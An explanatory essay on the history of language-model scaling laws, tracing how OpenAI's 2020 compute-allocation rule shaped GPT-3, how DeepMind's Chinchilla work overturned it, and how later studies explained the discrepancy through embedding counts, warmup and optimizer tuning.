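Brown, Mann and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text. The January allocation rule would have stopped training after about 20 billion tokens for the model with 1.3 billion parameters, about 47 billion for the one with 13 billion, and about 123 billion for the largest. They included the smaller models to see whether loss and performance on practical tasks changed smoothly with size.

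The seven smaller models together needed about a seventh as much compute as the largest. If OpenAI trained them first, it could have checked the trend up to 13 billion parameters before committing most of the money.

### The predicted and measured loss

The researchers plotted the loss of all eight models during training, along with six much smaller ones, against the compute used. They drew a power law through the plot:

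L = 2.57 · C^−0.048

C is again in petaflop-days. The trend from the January paper continued for another two orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations. At GPT-3's full compute budget, the line gives a loss of about 1.73.

This was a demanding test because GPT-3 used roughly 270 times as much compute as a standard run of the largest model in the January experiments, which took about 14 petaflop-days. If the trend had begun to flatten anywhere between those two scales, GPT-3's loss would have been well above the line.

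The line differs slightly from the law for minimum compute that OpenAI had published in January, which in the same form is L = 2.66 · C^−0.050. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a different mixture of text, so the levels of loss are not strictly comparable, but the slopes are comparable and nearly agree. The plot is therefore good evidence that the power law continued, but weaker evidence that OpenAI could have predicted GPT-3's final loss to two decimal places.

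It is also weak evidence for the allocation rule, because a model far from the best allocation can still have a loss close to the predicted one.

### GPT-3 and the January rule

The January constants make it possible to calculate what OpenAI's own rule would have recommended for GPT-3's budget. The exact parameter count was 174.6 billion, so the training compute was

6 × (174.6 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.14 × 10²³ operations

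or 3,640 petaflop-days. Putting this figure straight into the rule gives

N = 1.3 × 10⁹ × 3,640^0.73 ≈ 517 billion parameters

D = 2 × 10¹⁰ × 3,640^0.27 ≈ 183 billion tokens

But training a model of that size on that much text would take 1.8 times the compute OpenAI spent. The rule takes minimum compute as its input, but its constant for tokens applies to a run at the recommended batch size.

Kaplan and colleagues give a formula for converting actual compute into minimum compute:

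C_min = C / (1 + B/B_crit)

B is the batch size used, and B_crit is the recommended batch size. At the loss the January law predicts for GPT-3, B_crit is about 13.5 million tokens. OpenAI used 3.2 million, so C_min is the actual compute of 3,640 petaflop-days divided by 1.24, or about 2,950 petaflop-days. The rule then gives a model size of 443 billion parameters, and the actual compute is enough to train a model of that size on 118 billion tokens. If OpenAI had used the recommended batch size, C_min would have been half the actual compute, or 1,820 petaflop-days.

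| Plan for 3,640 petaflop-days | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| January rule, with GPT-3's batch size | 443 billion | 118 billion | 0.27 |
| January rule, with the recommended batch size | 312 billion | 168 billion | 0.54 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |

Under the rule, GPT-3 should therefore have been 1.8 to 2.5 times larger and trained on correspondingly less text. It had far fewer tokens per parameter than RoBERTa (about 5,600) or the largest T5 (about 90), but still well over the number the rule gave.

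By the January paper's estimate, GPT-3 was so far below the recommended size that training it should have wasted a noticeable amount of compute. For a recommended size of 443 billion parameters, the range that needs little extra compute starts at about 266 billion.

### The other version of the rule

The rule in the table comes from a direct fit to the best training runs, but OpenAI could also calculate the best size from its formula for model size and training steps, and that formula gives a very different answer.

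GPT-3 trained for about 94,000 steps, equivalent under the batch-size theory to about 18,000 steps with very large batches. With N = 175 billion and the fitted N_c of 6.5 × 10¹³, the formula gives a loss of about 1.58 after unlimited training. Stopping early adds about 0.20, or about 12% of that loss. The optimal figure under the same theory is about 10%, so GPT-3 was, if anything, slightly too large.

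With the minimum compute held at 2,950 petaflop-days, the formula gives the lowest loss at about 135 billion parameters. The predicted loss is 1.772 at that size, 1.775 at 175 billion parameters, and about 1.83 at 443 billion. The difference between the first two is far too small to matter.

The two versions had different starting points, although their close exponents had made them look consistent. At one petaflop-day, the direct fit gives a recommended size of 1.3 billion parameters and the formula about 0.6 billion. The gap widens with the budget, and at GPT-3's budget the two sizes differ by more than a factor of three.

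So GPT-3 matched the published rule loosely and the underlying formula closely. The close match could easily be a coincidence and doesn't show that OpenAI used the formula, whose constants come from models at least a hundred times smaller, trained on different text. Kaplan and colleagues also warned against trusting the formula for very large models that train for few steps, so it may understate how well a model with 443 billion parameters would perform.

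There were other reasons to choose a smaller model. It takes less memory and costs less to run after training, as Kaplan and colleagues noted. The team may also have wanted a round increase of about a hundred times over GPT-2's size; GPT-3 was 117 times as large. One sentence in the GPT-3 paper refers to results from a "200B" model, which could be a rounded figure or left over from an earlier plan.

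OpenAI could also have used more text out of caution about data. With only 118 billion tokens, the minimum loss under the January data law is about 1.79, slightly above the 1.78 predicted by the compute law. The direct rule would thus have put GPT-3 almost exactly where OpenAI expected the two laws to conflict. With 300 billion tokens, the minimum falls to about 1.64, well below 1.78. No public document shows that OpenAI chose the extra text for this reason.

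### Justifying the money and choosing the size

In his August 2020 talk, Brown was clearest about how the laws helped to justify the spending. He said GPT-2's results had only roughly indicated that larger models would do better, whereas the scaling-law group made "incredibly detailed predictions". He compared their result to a production function, which in economics is a formula for calculating output from inputs. He had contributed to the software for the January paper, but described himself as an "end consumer" of the laws and said their plots "kind of informed how we ended up doing GPT-3".

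He listed three predictions that GPT-3 was meant to test. The first was that the loss would keep falling with scale. The second was that larger models would get better at picking up patterns from the text they were given, which Kaplan and colleagues had seen in how the loss fell from the beginning of a passage to its end. The third was that a lower loss would bring better performance on practical tasks. He said the evidence for these predictions, taken together, was enough for OpenAI to invest in much more compute.

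The last prediction came from GPT-2's poor but improving results, not from the scaling laws. Without it, the case for GPT-3 would have been weak. The January laws predicted that the loss would fall from about 2.3 for a fully trained model of GPT-2's size to just under 1.8 for GPT-3, but a formula for loss cannot show whether that drop is worth paying for. Kaplan and colleagues had listed the link between loss and performance on useful tasks as something still to investigate.

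GPT-3's results supported the prediction on most tasks. Brown reported that the average score on 42 benchmarks rose with model size, but GPT-3 did little better than random guessing on tests of whether one sentence follows from another.

The laws did not make the investment feel safe either. Before training, Brown, one of the leading OpenAI engineers building the model, put the chance that the loss would stay on the predicted curve at about 60%. He said the physicists who had measured the laws were more confident because they had more "trust in the law of straight lines". OpenAI was willing to pay for the experiment even though Brown saw a substantial chance that the trend would end.

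In the post that introduced his book *The AGI Chronicles*, Roose gives more weight to belief and traces GPT-3 back to Amodei's memo. This is compatible with what Brown said. The memo could explain why OpenAI wanted to try larger models, and the laws could explain why it was prepared to increase the size a hundredfold in one step. But the memo cannot explain why GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, because the same motive applied equally to GPT-2.

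Brown discussed the subject again five years later in *Anthropic Co-founder* (2025), an interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator. By then he had helped to found Anthropic, whose business depends on scaling. A published summary of the interview describes the laws as a pivotal discovery that strengthened his belief in large models. It also credits him with the move from TPUs, Google's AI chips, to GPUs for GPT-3, whose size depended on what the engineers could get to run. The summary omits the 60% figure from his 2020 talk. It is unclear whether Brown or the summariser left it out, but the talk is the better guide to how certain the decision felt.

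The evidence that the scaling laws influenced GPT-3's size is weaker than the evidence that they influenced the spending on it. OpenAI's own paper shows that the laws guided the company's general move from existing practice toward a very large model trained on relatively little text. There is no comparable statement that anyone calculated 175 billion parameters from a formula, and the arithmetic fits one version of the rule but not the other.

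### How much of a lead the laws gave OpenAI

OpenAI's lead in knowledge was probably between four months and a year. The lower figure is the time from September 2019 to publication in January 2020. The upper figure is right if the researchers had a usable formula soon after their batch-size paper of December 2018. Half a year is a reasonable middle estimate, since the company would have had preliminary plots before the final fits.

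Publication did not immediately remove the advantage. Other laboratories could read the laws from January, but they could not see whether the trend would hold for a model a hundred times larger than GPT-2 until GPT-3 was published four months later, so any that waited for this evidence lost more time. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a commentary on GPT-3, the writer Gwern recalled that many people had expected such an increase in size to bring diminishing or even negative returns. He wrote that the continued gains surprised most observers, "including myself".

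The laws were also more useful in combination with Microsoft's cluster and a team already building the model than they were alone. A rival that believed the January paper on the day it appeared would still have needed thousands of processors, hundreds of billions of tokens and software to split one network across many machines. OpenAI published its method while GPT-3 was in progress, which suggests it did not regard the formulas as the hardest part to copy.

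## DeepMind, from Gopher to Chinchilla

Six months after OpenAI described GPT-3, DeepMind began training Gopher, a larger language model with 280 billion parameters. It used the same number of training tokens as GPT-3, 300 billion, or about one per parameter. In March 2022 a team of mostly the same researchers reported that Chinchilla, a model about a quarter of Gopher's size trained on more than four times as much text, was better on nearly every test they tried.

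### Gopher and the 2020 rule

DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021, a year after training it. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports, in its estimate of the model's carbon emissions, that Gopher trained for 920 hours in November and December 2020 on 4,096 of Google's TPU chips. Gopher's model card, a standard summary of a model's purpose and limits, is also dated December 2020, and the team had little reason to misstate these dates.

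DeepMind's Gopher team knew about OpenAI's scaling law. Their paper credits OpenAI and another group with finding power laws independently, and describes GPT-3 as the practical result of the gains these laws predicted. But its account of the models and the training contains no calculation that leads to Gopher's 280 billion parameters.

Applying the earlier GPT-3 arithmetic to Gopher's compute gives a recommended size of roughly 440 to 600 billion parameters, with 140 to 190 billion tokens. Gopher, like GPT-3, was therefore smaller than OpenAI's rule recommended. Gopher took 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3, and scaling GPT-3 up by the rule would have given about 247 billion parameters and 340 billion tokens. DeepMind instead put all of the extra compute into parameters. It also used 300 billion tokens for each of the five smaller Gopher models, the smallest of which had only 44 million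 parameters.

DeepMind had enough text to train Gopher on far more tokens. Its collection, MassiveText, held about 2.35 trillion tokens, and Gopher's training used 12.8% of them. DeepMind most likely took from OpenAI the general lesson that model size matters most, took the token count from GPT-3, and did not work out for itself the best way to split compute between model size and data.

In the January 2022 version of their paper, Rae and colleagues plotted loss against model size and found a nearly straight line from 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters. Gopher's loss was noticeably above that line on most of the texts. They suggested that either Gopher was "under-trained" or the power law stops holding at that scale.

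The same paper describes a third possible cause, the low-precision number format in which DeepMind had stored Gopher's parameters to save memory. Training changes each parameter by tiny amounts, and rounding erased many of these changes, so parts of the network stopped learning for long stretches. Gopher's disappointing loss was therefore only weak evidence that it had been trained on too little text.

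### Three ways to find the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In their main analysis, they matched each run's learning-rate schedule to its planned length. OpenAI had used one schedule for all its runs, and the DeepMind team considers this a major reason the two laboratories disagreed. The team then estimated the best split between parameters and tokens in three ways.

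In their first analysis, the Chinchilla team trained each size of model four times, with planned lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16, and recorded how the loss fell as compute increased. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and the number of tokens processed so far. Power laws fitted to these results gave an exponent of 0.50 for both parameters and tokens. The lowest-loss runs were always in the last 15% of their schedules, so a model was most efficient only when its training was nearly complete.

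In another approach, Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations and trained models of various sizes at each, using fewer tokens for the larger ones. At every budget, the loss fell and then rose as model size increased, because the smallest models had too little capacity and the largest were trained on too little text. They fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took its lowest point as the best model size. They found that the best size grew with compute to the power of 0.49, and the number of training tokens to the power of 0.51.

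Finally, they fitted a formula to the final losses of all these runs:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

This is the core of the MIT formula of 2019 with new constants. The first term, 1.69, is the irreducible loss, the second is the loss from limited model size, and the third is the loss from limited data. According to the formula, the best model size grows as compute to the power of 0.46, and the best amount of data as compute to the power of 0.54.

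| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Best size for Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 67 billion |
| Fixed compute budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 | about 60 billion |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 40 billion |
| OpenAI's rule of 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 440 to 600 billion |

Based on the training curves, the best ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter at every scale. A model with 1 billion parameters would need 20.2 billion tokens, one with 10 billion parameters would need 205 billion, and one with a trillion would need 21.2 trillion. A model of GPT-3's size would need 3.7 trillion tokens, more than twelve times what OpenAI used.

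The fixed-budget method also gave nearly equal exponents on two other collections: 0.50 and 0.50 on a public set of web pages, and 0.53 and 0.47 on computer code. The equal split was therefore not peculiar to DeepMind's mixture of text. Like OpenAI's experiments, though, these all came from one laboratory with one training procedure.

The bigger uncertainty was whether the results would hold at Gopher's scale. The largest of the nine budgets was about half a percent of Gopher's compute, so the fixed-budget method had to extrapolate nearly 200-fold. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw that at high compute, the best model size grew slightly more slowly than a power law would predict. They didn't account for this in their fits, and warned that they might still be recommending models that were too large.

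### Chinchilla against Gopher

DeepMind tested the prediction by training one large model, Chinchilla, with roughly the compute it had used for Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Like Gopher, it had 80 layers, but each was half as wide.

The three methods had given estimates of 40 to 70 billion parameters, and the team chose the top of that range partly because of the available data. With 40 billion parameters, the same compute would have been enough to train on about 2.4 trillion tokens, slightly more than MassiveText contained. Even training on 1.4 trillion tokens meant repeating some of the web pages and going through Wikipedia more than three times.

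| Test | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 74.5% | 77.4% |
| Natural Questions, facts from memory, after 64 examples | 28.2% | 35.5% |
| HellaSwag, common sense | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 81.8% | 81.8% |

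Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects and did worse in four, including college mathematics and formal logic. GPT-3 had scored 43.9% on MMLU. Forecasters surveyed in 2021 had expected the best model to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early. It also had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public collection of test texts. Hoffmann and colleagues give this result less weight because the more text a model is trained on, the more likely that text is to include some of the test material.

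The comparison was not perfectly controlled. By the time DeepMind trained Chinchilla, it had fixed the precision problem, switched to an improved training algorithm, AdamW, and slightly changed the mixture of text and how it was split into tokens. In a trial with a 680-million-parameter model, the new algorithm and higher precision together clearly beat Gopher's setup, so some of Chinchilla's advantage must have come from better engineering. To measure how much, DeepMind would have had to retrain a 280-billion-parameter model with the new setup.

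The two models' training compute was also only roughly equal. The simple formula 6·N·D gives 5.0 × 10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla, about 17% more. DeepMind used a more detailed count and treated the two totals as equal.

A smaller experiment better isolated the effect of how compute is split between model size and training data. For a budget of 10²¹ operations, Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the best model would have 4.68 billion parameters by OpenAI's rule and 2.86 billion by their own training curves. (OpenAI's constants give 4.68 billion if the run uses the recommended batch size.) They trained a model close to each size with the same batch size, learning rate and model proportions, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss. But the two rules still give similar sizes at this scale, so the result is little evidence about budgets hundreds of times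 larger.

The evidence for the new split comes from both the 400 runs, which established the trend with consistent settings, and Chinchilla, which showed that the split still worked at a much larger scale. Even if better engineering accounted for much of Chinchilla's gain over Gopher, having a quarter of the parameters clearly did not hurt its performance. It also needed only about a quarter as much compute each time it was used.

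### The error in the fitted formula

The formula's estimate of 40 billion parameters disagreed with the other two estimates. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference to the slight bend at high compute, to which the formula's fitting procedure gave extra weight. Two years later, four researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, found a simpler cause.

Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil, Matthew Barnett and Josh You did not have DeepMind's measurements, so for *Chinchilla Scaling* they recovered them from a chart in the 2022 paper. Each run was a coloured dot. The position of the dot gave the model's size and compute, and the colour gave its loss to within about 0.01. They recovered 245 runs, set aside five with unusually high losses, and fitted the same formula to the rest:

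L(N, D) = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The irreducible loss and the data exponent both differed from DeepMind's by far more than chance would explain, but the parameter exponent hardly changed.

DeepMind's stated uncertainty was also far too small. The 2022 paper put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500.

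They traced the poor fit to two mistakes. One was rounding the exponent for data from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published formula. Because D is very large, even this small change inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens, which explained most of the visible misfit.

The other mistake was that DeepMind's fitting program stopped too early. A fitting program adjusts the constants step by step and stops when further steps barely reduce the total error. DeepMind's program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. The program also stopped too early when DeepMind refitted the formula on random samples of its runs to see how much the constants varied. Each refit ended close to its starting point, so the results looked almost identical.

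According to *Chinchilla Scaling*, Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the 2022 paper, confirmed on Twitter that averaging had caused the early stopping and the narrow ranges.

The correction made the 2022 advice more convincing, because the new constants imply that parameters should grow as compute to the power 0.51, in line with the other two methods. For Gopher's compute, the original formula gives 40 billion parameters and about 2.4 trillion tokens. The corrected one gives 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, which is almost exactly the size and training data of Chinchilla, the model DeepMind had built.

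The two versions also give different accounts of what was wrong with Gopher:

| Part of the predicted loss (rounded) | Gopher, original | Chinchilla, original | Gopher, corrected | Chinchilla, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| From limited size | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| From limited data | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.97 | 1.92 | 2.00 | 1.97 |

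In both versions, Gopher's limited training text raises its loss much more than its limited size does. For Chinchilla, the two effects are about equal only in the corrected version, and they should be about equal when compute is split optimally between size and text and the exponents are similar. Both versions predict only a small improvement from Gopher to Chinchilla, 0.03 to 0.05 nats per token, so better engineering could easily have contributed to Chinchilla's higher scores.

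The correction did not settle the exact ratio either. For runs of 10²⁶ operations or more, over 170 times Gopher's compute, Besiroglu and colleagues found that ratios from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter were consistent with the data. A ratio of 20 is a good rule of thumb near Chinchilla's scale but only a rough guess far beyond it.

### Later checks

Researchers have repeatedly re-examined the 2022 analysis. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) altered parts of it and found that the advice on how to split compute between model size and training data still held.

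Researchers have also questioned the fixed-budget method. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites a paper by Czech and colleagues from the same year on "systematic biases" in fitting parabolas to the valleys. A bias could arise because a parabola is symmetric, but the valley that DeepMind's formula describes is symmetric only if the exponents for parameters and data are equal. The exponents are nearly equal in the corrected formula, so the error should be small as long as the tested sizes are spread evenly around the best one.

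The formula may also be too simple, because it assumes that a shortage of parameters and a shortage of data raise the loss independently. *Skaling* (2026) combines it with a link between the two like the one OpenAI used in 2020. On one full set of measurements, the combined formula's error when predicting larger models was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, 0.47 against 1.48. For the most distant predictions in that set, the errors were nearly equal, at 2.32 and 2.46.

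Such disputes are common in this field. *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey by Li and colleagues, covers more than 50 papers on scaling laws and finds that many omit details needed to reproduce their conclusions. DeepMind described its fitting procedure in unusual detail, including the starting values, which helped outsiders find the mistake even though they had to read the data off a figure.

### How long DeepMind held the result

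DeepMind published the Chinchilla paper on 29 March 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues don't say when they did the 400 runs or trained Chinchilla, apart from a model card marked March 2022. The surrounding dates still put some limits on when this work could have happened.

DeepMind almost certainly did not know the 2022 rule when it began training Gopher in November 2020. If it had, it would hardly have trained a 280-billion-parameter model for 920 hours on 4,096 chips and left seven-eighths of its text unused. It therefore cannot have known the rule for much more than 16 months before publishing it.

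DeepMind chose Chinchilla's size from its scaling analysis, so it had the main findings before it trained the model. Training would have taken 38 days at Gopher's pace, or less with newer or more chips. The team then had to test the model on about 150 tasks and write the paper. DeepMind had therefore probably settled on 70 billion parameters by January 2022 at the latest, and so knew the rule at least two months before anyone outside the company.

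| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November and December 2020 | DeepMind trains Gopher on 300 billion tokens |
| December 2021 | DeepMind publishes Gopher |
| January 2022 | A revised version of the Gopher paper raises the possibility that the model is under-trained |
| February 2022 | DeepMind researchers publish a scaling study with a fixed number of tokens |
| 29 March 2022 | DeepMind publishes the new rule and Chinchilla |

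Twenty of the Chinchilla paper's 22 authors are also listed on the Gopher paper. This overlap is weak evidence that some of them already knew Gopher was under-trained when they suggested it might be. The suggestion alone cannot prove that they knew, because anyone looking at the plot could have made it.

The February paper suggests that DeepMind discovered the new rule fairly late. In it, Clark and colleagues studied networks that use only some of their parameters for each token, and trained them all on the same number of tokens. All four researchers who share lead credit for Chinchilla co-wrote the paper. In March, they wrote that using the same number of tokens might have led them to underestimate the benefits of such networks. They would probably have designed the experiments differently if they had known the rule from the start.

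Another DeepMind project, published in December 2021, let a model look up passages in a huge text collection while it made predictions. A 7-billion-parameter model with this ability came close to GPT-3 at predicting text. Hoffmann and colleagues later took this as a sign that the amount of data mattered more than people had thought.

Together, these clues best fit a discovery in the second half of 2021, which would give DeepMind a lead of three to nine months. This is an educated guess, and an internal plot with a date on it could easily shift the estimate in either direction.

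### Why DeepMind published it

The result was commercially valuable. By publishing it, DeepMind showed every competitor how to train a better model with the same computing power, and one that would cost less to run. Google, DeepMind's parent company, could have kept the result private and used it while others went on training oversized models. The paper doesn't explain why DeepMind published the result, but several circumstances make the decision less surprising.

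Neither model was a product, so publishing the rule put no existing sales at risk. According to both model cards, the intended users were DeepMind's own researchers, and the company would not release the model to the public. Researchers in the field also build their reputations on papers. DeepMind had published three related papers in the preceding four months, so holding this one back would have been an exception.

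DeepMind also kept the parts that were hardest to replace. It released neither Chinchilla nor its training dataset, MassiveText, and it published its measurements only as charts. A rival could learn the rule quickly from the paper, but still had to find over a trillion tokens of good text and thousands of chips. The rule would have been difficult to keep secret for long. Hoffmann and colleagues describe their methods as "easy to reproduce", and any laboratory that could afford a few hundred small training runs could have found much the same answer.

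DeepMind had waited a year to announce Gopher, though, and a similar delay for Chinchilla could have kept the rule private until 2023. The shorter delay suggests that nobody with the power to stop publication thought the rule was worth keeping secret, or that those who did lost the argument. The paper's acknowledgements thank Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, for comments on the manuscript, so he at least knew about the decision.

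## Why the 2020 rule was wrong and who noticed before March 2022

DeepMind corrected OpenAI's allocation rule in its 2022 paper but only suggested a cause for the error. The suggested cause was OpenAI's use of one learning-rate schedule, about 131 billion tokens long, for all its models. The learning rate normally falls towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss further. After 5 billion tokens of such a long schedule, the learning rate is still near its peak, so the loss is higher than in a run designed to end there. This would make short runs look worse than they should, which at small budgets would favour small models trained on more text. The best model size would then seem to grow too fast as budgets increased.

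The explanation was plausible but incomplete. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues point out in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) that DeepMind had shown that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but not that it changes the best split between parameters and tokens. A higher loss changes the best model size only if it affects some models more than others. They and another group tested whether the schedule changes the split in 2024, and both found that the falling learning rate explained very little.

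### Changing one factor at a time

Porian and colleagues began by reproducing OpenAI's mistake. They trained transformers of 16 sizes, from 5 million to 901 million parameters, on two collections of web text. OpenWebText2 resembles OpenAI's training data, and RefinedWeb resembles the web pages that made up about half of DeepMind's.

OpenAI's exponent of 0.73 included a correction for batch size. Without it, the best model size in the 2020 paper grew as C^0.88, so the team first tried to reproduce this figure and then changed the setup in stages.

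| Setup | Exponent, OpenWebText2 | Exponent, RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close copy of OpenAI's method | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Output layer counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Shorter warmup as well | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Falling learning rate matched to each run as well | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer tuned for each size, constant learning rate after warmup | 0.52 | 0.50 |

OpenAI's compute estimate left out the output layer, the last step of a language model, which calculates a score for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, this layer accounts for 94% of the smallest model in the experiment but only 8% of the largest. Training the smallest model therefore took about 16 times as much compute as OpenAI's method would have given.

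Warmup is the opening part of a run, in which the learning rate rises from near zero. OpenAI's warmup always lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens. By DeepMind's rule of thumb, a model with 5 million parameters needs only about 100 million tokens in total, so its best run would have ended long before the warmup did. Small models therefore had to train on extra text to get past the warmup. This made it seem that larger compute budgets needed few additional tokens and that most of the extra compute should go toward more parameters. Porian and colleagues instead set the number of warmup tokens equal to the number of parameters.

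Matching the learning rate decay to the length of each run, as DeepMind had recommended, changed the exponent by only about 0.03. The best runs at these budgets used at most 10 billion tokens, and by that point OpenAI's schedule would have lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%. Decay is still good practice because it reduced the loss substantially, but it had little effect on the best split of compute between model size and data.

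"Learning-rate schedule" can also include the warmup, and in that sense Hoffmann and colleagues were partly right. But their demonstration varied only the decay, and most later researchers understood them to mean the decay.

The last change was to the optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters. OpenAI's usual batch held about half a million tokens, so a small model training on 100 million tokens would get only about 200 updates. Porian and colleagues found that the best batch size ranged from about 41,000 tokens for their smallest model to 1.3 million for their largest. They also tuned the learning rate and, for small batches, made the optimizer average over more of its past steps.

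With these settings, they predicted a best model size for Chinchilla's compute that was within 15% of Chinchilla's actual size. That is impressive but probably a little lucky, because their largest compute budget in this analysis was more than 20,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. They had also tuned their settings at 20 tokens per parameter, which could favour DeepMind's ratio, although the effect appeared small in a further check.

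### What OpenAI had already corrected

OpenAI's correction for batch size had lowered the exponent from 0.88 to 0.73. Porian and colleagues checked the correction by tuning the optimizer while keeping OpenAI's compute count and long warmup, and they got 0.72. The output layer and the warmup can therefore account for nearly all of the error that remained in the published rule.

OpenAI's October 2020 study of images, video and mathematics had the same two faults. When Porian and colleagues kept both faults but tuned the optimizer, they got almost the same exponent as that study. The study's agreement with the January rule may therefore largely reflect a shared method.

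OpenAI's curve of loss against compute did little to reveal the error. Poor settings raised the loss of small models, while leaving the output layer out of the compute count made those models appear to need less compute to train. In the 2024 experiments, these two errors nearly cancelled, perhaps by coincidence, so the uncorrected curve almost matched the fully tuned one. A developer could therefore predict the loss accurately and still have the wrong balance between parameters and text. This may partly explain why GPT-3's success did not expose the problem.

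### How an exponent near 0.5 can look like 0.73

In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Tim Pearce of Microsoft Research and Jinyeop Song of MIT used DeepMind's results to estimate what DeepMind would have found if it had counted parameters as OpenAI did and studied models in OpenAI's size range.

The vocabulary and position parameters that OpenAI left out of its count are known as embeddings. In many models the same vocabulary table also serves as the output layer, so this is largely the omission that Porian and colleagues identified. The excluded parameters grow in proportion to the network's width. If a network keeps its general shape as it grows, its width rises as the cube root of the remaining parameters, N. For DeepMind's models, Pearce and Song found

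total parameters ≈ N + 47,491·N^(1/3)

They put this into DeepMind's formula for loss, with Epoch AI's corrected constants, and calculated which N gives the lowest loss when compute also excludes the embeddings. The answer is no longer a power law. Its local exponent, the slope at one point of the logarithmic plot, depends on the size of the model:

| Parameters without embeddings | Total parameters | Local exponent |
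|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0 million | 0.78 |
| 1 million | 5.7 million | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 20 million | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 122 million | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 1.05 billion | 0.54 |
| 10 billion | 10.1 billion | 0.52 |

The true exponent for total parameters is 0.51 at every model size, but a researcher who measures only small models and leaves out the embeddings will get a much higher one. Pearce and Song simulated 20 models across OpenAI's range, from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion, and fitted a single power law. Its exponent was 0.78, or 0.74 with DeepMind's original constants. Leaving out the embeddings would have hardly mattered for models with many billions of parameters.

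They also trained five very small models, with at most 4.6 million parameters. Counting all parameters gave an exponent of 0.49, and leaving out the embeddings gave 0.74. When they trained each model for several run lengths and matched the learning rate decay to each length, the exponent rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.49, although Hoffmann and colleagues had expected it to fall.

The two studies weight the causes of the gap differently. Pearce and Song's simulation can explain the whole gap without warmup, which moved the exponent by about 0.1 in Porian and colleagues' experiments. The effects probably overlap, so the share attributed to each depends partly on which one a researcher corrects first. Porian and colleagues have the stronger experimental evidence, because they used roughly a thousand times as much compute and varied the warmup directly. Pearce and Song contributed the mechanism,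 which they derived almost entirely from published figures.

The Chinese company DeepSeek suggested that data quality was another cause, since cleaner text might favour larger models. On OpenWebText2 it found an exponent of 0.58, compared with 0.52 in the tuned experiment above. Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek repeated some of the text. Even if the whole difference came from data quality, it would explain only a small part of the gap between 0.50 and 0.73.

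### Almeida's "bug"

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 24 June 2026) reviewed the research, including attempts to reconcile the two rules. In July, Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimizing language models at OpenAI, responded to the debate with a post called "Scaling Laws, Honestly". He argued that the original law was wrong because of a bug, and that the laboratories had not simply used different methods.

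The post reached a large audience in China through 新智元's article *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧* (roughly, "OpenAI disgraced: bug in the original scaling-law paper, a trillion in compute burned for nothing"). According to the article, Almeida blamed the fixed budget of about 130 billion tokens and the falling learning rate. A model almost stops improving as the rate approaches zero, which researchers could mistake for a sign that more text would not help. He also criticised OpenAI's statement that its results were "largely independent of learning rate schedule", which he considered true only within the fixed token budget.

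This explanation is close to DeepMind's, and the 2024 experiments count against it. The flattening occurs near the end of a 131-billion-token run, but the runs that determined the best split at small budgets stopped long before that. Almeida is right that the schedule contributed to the error, but the evidence points to the schedule's first 1.6 billion tokens. If the Chinese summary is accurate, he also gives too little weight to the output layer.

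Calling these mistakes a "bug" is misleading, because Kaplan and colleagues deliberately chose to exclude the embeddings and use a fixed warmup. The mistakes were in experimental design, and other researchers could find them because OpenAI's paper described both choices. The *(Mis)Fitting* survey found that many scaling-law papers are less open.

*Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, an online essay answering the Chinese article, defends the OpenAI researchers. It reports that Almeida admitted he had missed the problem too and asked only for a corrective note on the original paper. The essay also claims that any team would have gotten the same biased curve under the conditions of 2020. This is too generous, because a team could have counted the output layer or shortened the warmup as easily in 2020 as in 2024. But the essay argues persuasively that nobody has produced evidence of deception. A corrective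 note would be useful, since readers still use the original paper for its other results.

### Claims about wasted compute

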